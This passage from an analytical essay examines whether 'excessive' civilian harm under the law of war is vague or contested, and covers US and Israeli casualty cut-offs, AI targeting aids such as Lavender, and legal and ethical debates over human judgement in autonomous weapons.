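The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them "either effective or useful". Some people who work to reduce civilian harm regretted this. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, argued that civilians fare better when the limit is low. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that setting a number forced officials to discuss what harm was acceptable before a campaign. Marc Garlasco, who had selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003, regretted the change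 less because he did not trust the estimates. His team had relied on old Iraqi census figures, and he said nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones. A 2018 study co-written by the analyst Larry Lewis and quoted in Defense Daily also found that the process had "never been calibrated with real world data". The Pentagon replied that measuring the effect of a single tool would be impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties, but Lewis disagreed.

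The Pentagon later adopted a broader programme to prevent and respond to civilian harm. By October 2024 it had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts and established a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to the Stimson Center (2024). Such a programme can improve estimates and precautions without anyone having to specify how many deaths would be excessive.

### Israeli limits after October 2023

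The most detailed account of recent Israeli limits is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. It reports that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel. The order authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm.

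An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed that cap two days later. Attacks expected to endanger more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders, who gave it on a few occasions. Three officers said one of these strikes targeted the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Airwars estimated that the strike killed at least 125 other people. From November the army tightened some rules, halving the number of civilians who could be endangered in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

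The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters' efforts to hide among civilians, and their tunnels. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat.

The table applies the American and Israeli limits to an attack expected to kill 15 civilians.

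| Policy | Limit per attack | Attack expected to kill 15 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Within the limit |
| United States, most targets during much of the Obama administration | 0 | Needs higher approval |
| Israel, earlier wars in Gaza | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Usually needs higher approval |
| Israel, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | A mid-ranking officer may approve |
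| Israel, low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, after the limit was halved | 10 | Needs higher approval |

The proportionality rule is the same in all of these rows. When Israel's military leadership raised the limit to 20, it may have believed that killing each fighter had become more valuable because the threat was greater. It may have decided to accept more civilian deaths for the same advantage. Or it may have kept its view of what was excessive and trusted junior officers with more decisions. The officer's remark about an existential threat fits any of these explanations. We cannot tell from a single limit which one is right, just as we could not from a single answer in the survey by Statman and colleagues.

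The limit of 20 deaths applied to strikes on lookouts and money changers as well as militia commanders. Officers who treated it only as a limit on their authority still had to ask whether 20 deaths were excessive for killing one lookout. If they treated it as permission to cause up to 20 deaths, the army had in effect adopted the same threshold for targets of very different value. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, worried that officers might mistake the daily cap of 500 for a quota.

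A cut-off removes one kind of vagueness inside an army. A mid-ranking officer may approve 20 expected deaths but not 21, however vague the word "excessive" is. People outside the army can still reject the number. *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule*, a JURIST commentary from December 2025, objects that an attacker can call almost any death toll proportionate if nobody challenges the claim. It quotes an Israeli military spokesman who called a ratio of two dead civilians for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". The commentary argues that the law requires a judgement about each attack, not a ratio for the whole war. But even if every attack had killed two civilians and one fighter, a critic could accept the count and still deny that the ratio was positive. This is a sign of contestability by the first of our four tests, because stating a number has not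 ended the argument.

### Which aids armies use, and how officers treat them

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, lists reported uses of AI decision aids in targeting by Israel in Gaza and possibly Lebanon, by Russia and Ukraine, and by the United States against the Houthis in Yemen and the Red Sea.

Most of the aids whose details are available help people find and identify targets. The American Project Maven detects, classifies and tracks objects in video. An Israeli system called the Gospel cross-referenced phone calls, satellite images and phone signals. A database called Lavender listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants.

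Israeli officers often used a much simpler model to estimate how many civilians were in a building, according to Kingsley. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 100 people had lived in a building and three-quarters of the sector's residents seemed to have left, the estimate would be 25. But people crowd together in wartime, so the building might hold more people than before the war. Power cuts would also make people seem absent when only their phones were off. These errors could lead officers to approve an attack they would have considered excessive if they had known the true number.

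These systems help officers choose targets, locate them and estimate how many people are nearby. None is reported to judge whether harm is excessive. Officers vary in how carefully they check the output. In some Israeli units, officers confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing the person talk about their role in Hamas. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said that officers always verified the information.

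Estimates can also go out of date. In November 2023, Israeli aircraft targeted a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Eleven officers said that the army rarely tried to count dead civilians after a strike, which made it almost impossible to check the estimates.

### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey sees decision aids as the next step in a long effort to turn judgements about war into numbers. During the Vietnam War, American officials scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but the scores depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Critics named the mistake of ignoring whatever is hard to measure after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Computerised damage estimates and cut-off values followed. AI adds speed and can produce so many potential targets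 that officers have little time to think about each one.

Numbers could displace judgement in several ways. Officers may trust software without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. The first number they see may pull their own judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. They may also leave the reasoning to the software and, over time, become worse at reasoning without it. If a screen shows 100 expected deaths at the headquarters and a limit of 125, an officer who would otherwise have accepted no more than 50 may feel that somebody has already decided whether the attack is proportionate.

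These effects are plausible, but the evidence from targeting is thin. The concern about lost skill is based partly on evidence from medicine, where researchers found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI assistance. The officers in the survey by Statman and colleagues showed no clear sign of anchoring. An official limit might have more influence than a number in a questionnaire, since disobeying it has consequences. The Israeli units that reportedly relied on Lavender alone may have shown automation bias, but commanders were also pressing officers to find new targets quickly, and that pressure could explain the lack of checking equally well.

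In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner (2024) also expects AI to change how people judge attacks, but thinks it will make parts of the law more objective. Software needs definite instructions, so states that use it must specify things the law leaves open. For example, an army would have to set the probability required for a system to classify a person as not a civilian. Vestner suggests 80 per cent as a possible level. Fixed levels of probability would then gradually replace the standard of the reasonable commander. Vestner thinks this will probably affect human decisions too, because commanders will come to rely on the same tools.

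The argument is strongest for estimates of civilian harm. A good model of who is at home at night could reduce doubt about the facts, and investigators could test it by counting the dead. However, the American and Israeli armies have often neglected to do this counting.

The case for quantification is weaker for military advantage, because somebody must still decide which gains count. Vestner cites a computational model as evidence that armies can quantify excess. The model counts the safety of the attacker's own troops as part of the advantage, but lawyers disagree about whether it should count, and including it in the calculation does not settle that disagreement.

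For the comparison itself, Vestner's "objective" means little more than "explicit". The same model uses numerical weights to represent how important each value is, and somebody has to choose them. Two armies that chose different weights would both have made the rule more objective in this sense, but they could still disagree about the headquarters. Explicit weights have the advantage that people can criticise them, but only if the army lets anyone see them.

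Dorsey's worry applies to this comparison too, but removing the numbers would not settle it, because the experts in the survey had no official limit to follow and still disagreed widely. A number can also make people think harder. With a cut-off of zero, someone senior has to consider every attack expected to harm a civilian, whereas a cut-off of 20 lets an officer stop thinking about the civilians once the estimate is 20 or lower.

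### Information and recommendations

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, distinguishes decision aids that supply information from those that recommend a verdict on proportionality. She is concerned with human agency, by which she means people's participation in legal reasoning. Several people usually share that reasoning, including the commander, the staff and their lawyers.

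Woodcock considers decision aids' recommendations on proportionality unfit for use. A system that learns from past cases assesses an attack by its resemblance to them, whereas the law requires a judgement about the attack at hand. The system must also assign numbers to things that have no common measure. And it cannot value human life as people can, because people know from experience what it is to be mortal.

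The objection about past cases has weakened since Woodcock made it in 2023. A language model can now read a whole file and give reasons that cite its particular facts, as the models in *WARBENCH* had to do when they planned operations. The objection about valuing life is harder to answer, although officers who know what death means still do not agree on what is excessive.

Aids that only supply information can also influence a decision, though less visibly. Suppose a program shows the commander three ways to attack the headquarters, each expected to kill 100 civilians, and leaves out a fourth that would kill 40. The commander may weigh the 100 deaths carefully and still approve an attack that should not have been on the list. Woodcock also warns that such systems can be unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and that users may be unable to tell why a system selected some information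 and left out the rest.

### What armies do not record

Researchers cannot easily find out how often this happens, because of secrecy and because the officers who speak to journalists may not be typical. A record of approvals would also leave out the reasoning, so an officer who thought for an hour about 20 expected deaths would leave the same entry as one who merely saw that 20 was within the limit.

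Armies could investigate this themselves by having some officers record a verdict and a short reason both before and after the software shows its estimate or the limit. They could also compare decisions about targets of different value. If officers approve nearly every attack expected to kill 20 civilians, whether the target is a lookout or a senior commander, the limit has probably replaced their judgement. If they refuse most such attacks on lookouts, they are still weighing the deaths against the advantage. Investigators should also check whether far more estimates came to exactly 20 than to 19 or 21, because staff may have been adjusting their figures to avoid asking a superior.

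## Whether the law requires a human to make the judgement

The American and Israeli casualty limits rely on an officer to approve each attack, even if the officer only compares an estimate with a number. When a weapon selects its own targets, no officer approves the strike at the moment it happens. Additional Protocol I does not mention such weapons, but Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and refrain from any attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine can be one of those who decide.

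### If the weapon takes the commander's place

Sebastian Wuschka argues in *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, that an autonomous weapon should meet at least the standard of the reasonable military commander. That standard leaves a "margin of appreciation", a range of cases in which a commander may decide either way and human commanders consult their conscience. A programmer cannot foresee everything that might happen on a battlefield, and a fixed value for each kind of target would leave out the importance of a particular enemy leader or the state of the wider war. Wuschka concludes that the law does not allow armies to entrust the proportionality assessment to a machine.

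Wuschka also considers letting the machine choose at random among the options that its rules of engagement allow. The case for this is that human commanders also reach different and somewhat arbitrary decisions. Wuschka rejects the idea because Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing.

Wuschka's appeal to conscience is stronger if "excessive" is contestable than if it is merely vague. Suppose it is merely vague, and everyone accepts that any limit between 110 and 140 deaths is reasonable for the headquarters. If the staff expect 125 deaths, a machine that tosses a coin will reach a verdict that some reasonable commander could also have reached. Now suppose the rule is contestable, and the machine chooses at random between the rival limits of 50 and 125. It will approve an attack expected to kill 100 civilians about half the time, and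 whichever verdict it reaches, one group of officers will think it plainly wrong. Conscience matters more here because a commander who picks one of these limits takes a side and can defend the choice to those who object, although conscience does not tell the commander which side to take.

The same difficulty affects Wuschka's use of the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Wuschka argues that a machine cannot consult the public conscience. But members of the American public surveyed by Statman and colleagues disagreed widely, so a human commander who consulted them would not get a single answer.

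Part of the argument is also out of date, because Wuschka wrote before language models could give reasons about a particular attack. The remaining claim is that the weapon has to meet a commander's standard in the first place.

Rieke Arendt defends that claim in a reply on Völkerrechtsblog, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). Arendt calls a weapon autonomous only if it has some discretion of its own. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars, does not qualify, because it attacks whenever a signal matches its instructions, so people have in effect made the decision beforehand. But if a weapon can respond to the same signal in several ways, Arendt thinks the weapon decides. It is then among "those who plan or decide", so the final assessment of proportionality falls to the weapon rather than the human commander.

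Arendt nevertheless denies that such weapons are unlawful. Existing programs can simulate the effects of an attack, and officers could assign values to the targets they expect the weapon to meet. Nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing of harm against advantage, so Arendt would limit the weapon to attacks unlikely to harm civilians. Zając similarly proposes using autonomous weapons where there are no civilians.

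The inference from "the weapon chooses" to "the weapon owes the duty" is doubtful. A guard dog chooses whom to bite, but the law places the duty of care on its owner. The 1977 Protocol presumably places the duty on people too, since a missile cannot obey a treaty or stand trial for breaking one. Arendt's reading would also let commanders escape the duty by launching a weapon that has enough discretion.

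The meaning of "excessive" doesn't affect whether "those" can include a machine, so this step depends on neither vagueness nor contestability. But Arendt's restriction to attacks without civilian harm depends on the difficulty of weighing, because a programmer could supply the missing method if everyone agreed on an exact weight.

### If the commander remains responsible

Rebecca Crootof had already replied to Wuschka in another Völkerrechtsblog post, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She argues that autonomous weapons are weapons, not commanders, and that the reasonable commander standard applies to the person who deploys them. The use of the weapon has to be lawful given what that person knows when deploying it, but they do not have to foresee every possible situation.

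Crootof also uses the Harpy as an example. The commander who launches it knows what kind of target it seeks, in what area and for how long, but not which radar it will attack. If every attack it could make within those limits would be proportionate, the commander may launch it. Crootof would not generally authorise long unsupervised missions, or missions in unfamiliar surroundings where the weapon might behave unpredictably.

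Two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, take a similar position in *Out of the loop*. They deny that autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves and leave the legal judgement with the people who set a weapon's limits and deploy it. Wood (2025) likewise argues that the principle of distinction regulates how armies use weapons, not the weapons themselves. For Wood, the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care. The answer may restrict where and when they use autonomous weapons, but it cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

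This reading fits the wording of Article 57 better, but it requires commanders to judge, before launch, every attack the weapon might make. They can probably do so for a Harpy over open sea. It would be much harder over a town, where one radar may stand in an empty yard and the next beside a school. Wood's argument shows that some uses are lawful, which is enough to defeat a blanket ban but does not help a commander decide whether to launch the weapon over the town.

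None of these arguments depends on vagueness or contestability, because they concern who must judge and when. They don't settle the value judgement about how many deaths to accept. An officer who would accept 50 deaths and one who would accept 125 could both follow Crootof's advice and send out weapons with different instructions.

*Autonomy in the Battlespace*, by contrast, argues from the lack of a generally accepted definition of what proportionality requires in each situation. It concludes that, with current technology, armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in only a fraction of modern operations. Either vagueness or contestability could explain why there is no accepted definition. But human commanders do not have one either, and the law still allows them to attack. The missing definition counts specifically against machines only if the law gives commanders a discretion that it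 denies to software.

### When a commander can verify the target

The duty to verify a target is also part of customary law. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and picking out the particular person or object to attack.

Sari describes target selection in military doctrine as a process in which people and machines gradually narrow a pool of candidates. With an autonomous weapon, a person usually chooses a category, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon finds a member of it. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual thing the weapon attacks. The duty therefore lasts until the weapon has identified that thing, so nobody can fully discharge it when they activate the weapon.

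Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so attackers have to verify the target before they can assess whether the harm would be excessive. If they cannot finish verifying the target when they activate the weapon, they cannot finish the proportionality assessment then either. Sari agrees with Crootof that people choose what the weapon looks for, but does not accept that their legal work can end when they launch it.

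A supporter of Crootof could reply that commanders can make a conditional judgement, such as that the weapon may attack any building that proves to be an enemy headquarters, provided that it estimates no more than 100 civilian deaths. Zając's price tags work this way. Whether such a judgement satisfies Article 57 depends on whether the commander must assess each building individually or may assess in advance all buildings that meet a description. The question would remain even if every state agreed on an exact limit for civilian deaths, so Sari's argument depends on neither vagueness nor contestability.

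### The position of the Red Cross

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), the ICRC interprets the law as requiring humans to determine whether an attack is lawful. It notes that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through human decisions, and that Article 57 expressly addresses people who plan attacks. On this reading, machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must also determine whether the machines' work is good enough to rely on. In a summary added to a later version, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC says that people cannot delegate these determinations to "machine processes".

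The ICRC writes that deciding who is a combatant and what is a military objective requires "context-specific and values-based assessments", which nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy loses protection from attack while doing so, but one who steals them to sell does not, even though a sensor might record the same movements in both cases.

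But this passage is about distinction. On proportionality, the ICRC emphasises how much the expected harm and the military advantage vary with time and place. Suppose every state agreed that an attack on a headquarters may kill up to 100 civilians. A commander who did not know which building the weapon would strike, or when, still could not tell whether the attack would stay within the limit. This argument depends on uncertainty about the facts, so it would hold even if "excessive" were perfectly precise and undisputed.

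The ICRC also holds that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, but that all of these attacks begin when a person activates it. It argues that humans have to make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation. It also compares this with a treaty on landmines, under which several rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The first argument assumes that a human must make the assessment, so someone who assigned the assessment to the weapon, as Arendt does, would have no reason to accept the argument.

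Commanders therefore have to consider every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must allow for any change they could reasonably foresee. They also have to weigh each strike separately, unless the strikes belong to one concerted attack, such as a hunt for all the radars of a single air-defence system.

The ICRC thinks commanders can judge the proportionality of attacks by autonomous weapons only if the use of those weapons is strictly limited. It wants a treaty to restrict them to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in situations without civilians. The treaty would also limit how long the weapons operate, how far they range and how many targets they attack. A person would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapons as far as feasible, and where this was not feasible, the weapons would have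 to destroy or neutralise themselves. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that target people directly and weapons whose effects users cannot predict.

The headquarters attack would fail this test because civilians live nearby. If the enemy had taken over an office block for its headquarters, the building would also be a military objective only because of its present use, which could end before the weapon arrived.

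The ICRC says its proposed limits follow from principles of existing law. It also says states disagree about which limits those principles require, which is one reason it wants a treaty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, Martin (2025) considers whether the law of armed conflict itself needs to change. Martin thinks scholars have neglected this question while debating whether the weapons can comply with the present rules.

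### Approved at noon, changed by three o'clock

Suppose that at noon a commander launches a weapon to circle over a town until five o'clock. It will attack the first building that gives off the radio signals of an enemy headquarters. The staff expect the attack to kill about 100 civilians and confuse the enemy for five days. The commander accepts up to 20 civilian deaths for each day of confusion, so the weapon's limit is 100 deaths. At three o'clock it finds a headquarters, but attacking it would now kill 180 civilians.

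If the number has risen because a market opens there every afternoon, the staff could have foreseen it. On the ICRC's reading, the commander should have taken the market into account at noon, so the original decision was faulty. If the number has risen because refugees arrived without warning, the decision at noon may have been lawful, but that does not entitle anyone to let the attack continue once they know about the refugees.

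Article 57 places some duties on "those who plan or decide", but it does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. The commander can suspend the attack, and so can an operator watching a video link with the means to stop the weapon. If the link fails, only the weapon can hold fire. It could do so here without judging what is excessive, because its estimate of 180 deaths is above the limit of 100.

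A fixed limit gives less protection if the military advantage changes too. Suppose that by three o'clock the enemy has moved half of its equipment elsewhere, so destroying the headquarters would gain only two days. At 20 deaths per day, the limit should fall to 40. If the weapon's limit is still 100 and its estimate is 90 deaths, it will attack, violating the commander's own standard, which has not changed since noon.

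Now suppose the facts stay the same, with 100 expected deaths and five days of confusion, but a new officer takes over at three o'clock. This officer accepts only 10 deaths per day of confusion, so the limit would be 50. Gillard's view that subordinates should not redo an assessment on unchanged facts suggests that the judgement made at noon still stands, at least if the new officer is junior to the commander. Haque's view that everyone involved has to obey the proportionality rule suggests that an officer who finds the harm clearly excessive must stop the attack. Unlike the earlier cases, this is a conflict between standards, so a better video link would not resolve it.

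Lawyers have not settled how long a judgement made before an attack remains valid. SIPRI (2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats as open how far in advance people may make the legal assessments, how long these remain valid after the weapon is activated, and whether people must keep them up to date. The ICRC answers that attackers should keep collecting and analysing information during the attack as far as feasible.

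Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the weapon, but the ICRC does not let commanders use the weapon's limitations as an excuse. If they could send a crewed aircraft whose pilot would watch the building until the last minute, the rules on precautions may require them to do so. On Sari's account, a person or a machine must still verify at three o'clock that the building is a headquarters. Arendt would not let a weapon with its own discretion attack at all, because civilians are likely to die.

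### Where states stood at the end of 2026

States have repeatedly endorsed human judgement in general terms. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, affirmed that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with the law. In a 2022 statement that the ICRC cites, 70 states called for appropriate human control, judgement and involvement. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon they cannot use lawfully, while recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

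The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that the expert group discussed, came closer to the proportionality rule. One paragraph required any use of autonomous weapons to comply with the law, including proportionality, and the next called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a few participants wanted stronger wording so that people would always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

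These texts treat proportionality as one of several rules that require human judgement in context, but they do not explain why it requires this. Governments could therefore accept the same wording for different reasons. One might want a person involved because civilians move around, another because "excessive" has borderline cases, and a third because someone has to answer for a disputed choice of values.

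The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. In August, the ICRC had praised the draft report in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for requiring human judgement and control and listing specific measures to implement them. But the ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and did not prohibit those that target people.

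Those who agreed on the words "human judgement" did not necessarily agree on what they require. Before the report was adopted, Turkey's representative stated that these references "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. An automatic United Nations transcript records this statement and the chair's explanation of which weapons the report covers. Under that explanation, the report excludes weapons used against a "specific group of targets" that personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. The exception does not apply if personnel specify only a category and the weapon determines which members to attack. The report would therefore cover the weapon that looks for any building with a headquarters' radio signals, but probably not a missile aimed at a building the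 commander had picked out, even if it took three hours to arrive.

According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Review Conference in November gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument that may or may not be binding. Most participating governments said the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

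At the end of 2026, no treaty expressly required a human to judge the proportionality of each strike by an autonomous weapon. Anyone who thinks the law already requires this has to derive it from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the corresponding customary rules. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, so for them the customary rules matter most.

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, from January 2023. Sari still cited it in 2026 for the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that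 varies with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every strike.

An American commander who set the limit of 100 deaths at noon could therefore comply with the directive without approving the strike at three o'clock, as long as the weapon had passed its reviews and the attack was otherwise lawful. A commander who set the limit at 50 could also comply. The directive regulates how people take part in the use of force, but leaves them to decide how many civilian deaths an attack on a headquarters would justify.

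## Whether moral disagreement is a reason to keep humans deciding

Even if the law lets a commander choose a limit of 50 deaths or 100 and leave the rest to a weapon, doing so may still be wrong. Someone might see the disagreement over the limit as a reason to keep software out of the decision. The argument would run as follows:

1. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive requires a choice between rival views of how much civilian lives weigh against military gain.
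2. A program applies a weight that its makers fixed in advance, either deliberately or through training.
3. Nobody has the authority to fix that weight for everyone it affects.
4. So people must decide each case.

### From rival values to human decision

In *Double Elevation*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of war, Kalpouzos (2020) cites Haque to support something like the first premise. Haque thinks that disagreements about proportionality are "substantive, not semantic", and come from contestability rather than vagueness. The survey of experts supports this only in part, because some experts may have pictured different facts or found the case borderline. Many attacks also don't require choosing between rival views, because people with different thresholds would judge them the same way.

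The argument would be much weaker if "excessive" were merely vague, because a programmer could then pick a limit within the borderline range without overruling anyone's convictions.

The second premise is true, but a commander can fix a weight in advance by setting a limit for one building an hour before the attack. Armies also fix policies in advance for human officers, as the American and Israeli casualty limits show. But officers could still refuse an attack that fell within those limits, which a weapon with a fixed threshold cannot do.

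The claim about authority is plausible if authority has to come from the people who may die. The residents around the headquarters did not choose the programmer and cannot appeal against the weight, but they did not choose the enemy commander either. A commander who personally decides that 100 deaths are justified imposes a disputed weight on those 100 people just as much as a program would.

Moral disagreement therefore does not show that humans must keep deciding. If nobody may impose a disputed weight on others, nobody may carry out the attack, with or without software. Even if people must decide, they need not decide case by case. A text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. On that view, officers who choose, test and revise a weight are already exercising control.

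*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that anyone who wants governments to give up a potentially transformative technology must meet a substantial burden of proof. It lists differences between cultures and individuals over the use of weapons among the objections that fail to do so. That seems right if the objection is only that people disagree. Those who want humans to keep deciding have to show that a commander's choice is better than a programmer's for some other reason.

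### Authority that nobody may delegate

The philosopher Peter Asaro believes that people must not delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, a view Kahn (2022) calls "Prohibitionism". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes his argument that any system of justice for human beings must rely on human reason. On this view, no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable substitute, so officers may delegate their authority to subordinates only because subordinates are responsible people too.

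Asaro also thinks that the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed beforehand, because people partly set them by making proportionality judgements. If so, nobody can write down a weight until somebody has judged the case. This would explain why people must decide each case, but they could still write the weight down afterwards. An officer who accepts 20 deaths for each day of enemy confusion on Monday needs a reason to accept 40 on Tuesday. Without one, treating people equally means using Monday's weight again, which a program can do.

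The comparison with justice is also weaker than it looks. Human judgement is valuable in court partly because defendants can question witnesses, present their own case and appeal. The people around the headquarters can do none of this before the bomb falls, whether a human or a machine decides to drop it.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, attacks all such objections. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no anger or fear, whereas real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. His main complaint is that *deontological* objections, which appeal to duty or dignity rather than consequences, would forbid autonomous weapons even if using them meant fewer civilian deaths.

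Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025) answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, published in the online edition of the Harvard National Security Journal. They deny that critics need to believe in ideal soldiers. Their concern is that machines have no conception of the value of life. They also doubt that anyone can measure the costs and benefits of these weapons as easily as Heller assumes.

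They also disagree about whether an autonomous weapon takes over a decision at all. Heller argues that a person has already decided what kinds of target it will attack. Schwarz and Renic reply that this person cannot know exactly what the weapon will do, and that new systems choose targets using much broader criteria than older torpedoes and mines did. Both points have merit, because how much a person delegates depends on the instructions. A commander who sets a limit of 100 deaths for one building has delegated only the estimate of how many people will die. If the commander instead tells a language model to avoid "excessive" harm, the commander has also delegated how much weight to give those deaths, and perhaps nobody has chosen that weight. Asaro's objection is much stronger in the second case.

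In a further reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) calls his position an empirical prediction that could be wrong. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and he puts the burden of showing this on the state that wants to use it. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

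Heller's challenge is hard to answer when the human and the machine use the same weight. If both would accept up to 100 deaths and the machine estimates deaths more accurately, insisting that the human decide leads to more deaths without changing the weight. But when their weights differ, people cannot agree on what counts as complying better. Suppose a machine with perfect estimates and a threshold of 125 approves an attack expected to kill 100 people, and an officer with a threshold of 50 refuses it. The machine has broken the law by the officer's standard but not by its own. Heller's examples of rules that suit machines, such as recognising tanks, uniforms and raised hands, concern distinction, where there is usually a fact to get right.

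### Someone to answer for the judgement

Another argument is that whoever makes a judgement about killing must hold it for reasons and be able to answer for it. Kalpouzos writes that people must "take responsibility for the rules governing our violence", and that reducing those rules to an algorithm abandons this responsibility. Schwarz and Renic similarly argue that soldiers who fire into an area without knowing who is there still understand what killing is and can take responsibility for it.

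Kalpouzos relies partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a program would need something like a human body, with its needs, pleasures and pains, to see what matters in a situation as people do. Kalpouzos concluded in 2020 that machine learning only mimics thought. This was a poor forecast of what software could do, because the best models in *WARBENCH* planned operations that mostly satisfied a checklist written by legal experts. The point about responsibility has held up better, since nobody can put a language model on trial or expect it to make amends, even though it can give reasons for accepting 100 deaths.

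Contestability makes answerability more important. "We had to draw the line somewhere" is a fair answer to a bereaved family if the limit is merely vague, but if it is contested, somebody owes them a reason why a day of enemy confusion was worth the lives of 20 of their neighbours and not 10.

The best reply is that whoever chose the weight can give that reason. A commander who spent an afternoon choosing a limit may give a better explanation than an officer who approved a strike in seconds. An army would need to record who set each weight, but would not need a person to judge every strike.

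But suppose that while the weapon is circling, the two sides announce a ceasefire that will begin in an hour, and the weapon then destroys the headquarters within its limit. The commander can defend the limit, but nobody decided to strike at that moment, so there is no such decision to defend. This is a good reason to keep a person in contact with the weapon, but it would be just as good if everyone agreed on the weight.

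### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than people do. They still object, because the law permits attacks on military targets but never requires them. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and did not shoot, although the law would have allowed it. They fear that an autonomous weapon would apply "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets".

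Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself more than the compassion behind it. They connect this choice to human dignity, since soldiers can refuse to follow a script and their targets can hope to be spared. They think it also fits the law's humanitarian ethos, which treats violence as a regrettable compromise.

This argument does not depend on contestability. An officer could spare the headquarters out of pity even if every state agreed that 100 deaths were acceptable. But contestability makes the danger worse. If the designers read the law permissively, the limit is 125 deaths rather than 50, and no officer with a stricter reading can stop the strike.

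Designers could also make a weapon hold back, by giving it a lower weight than they think the law allows or having it pass over some lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, but they see little sign that states plan to do it, and they point out that such mercy would still be programmed in advance.

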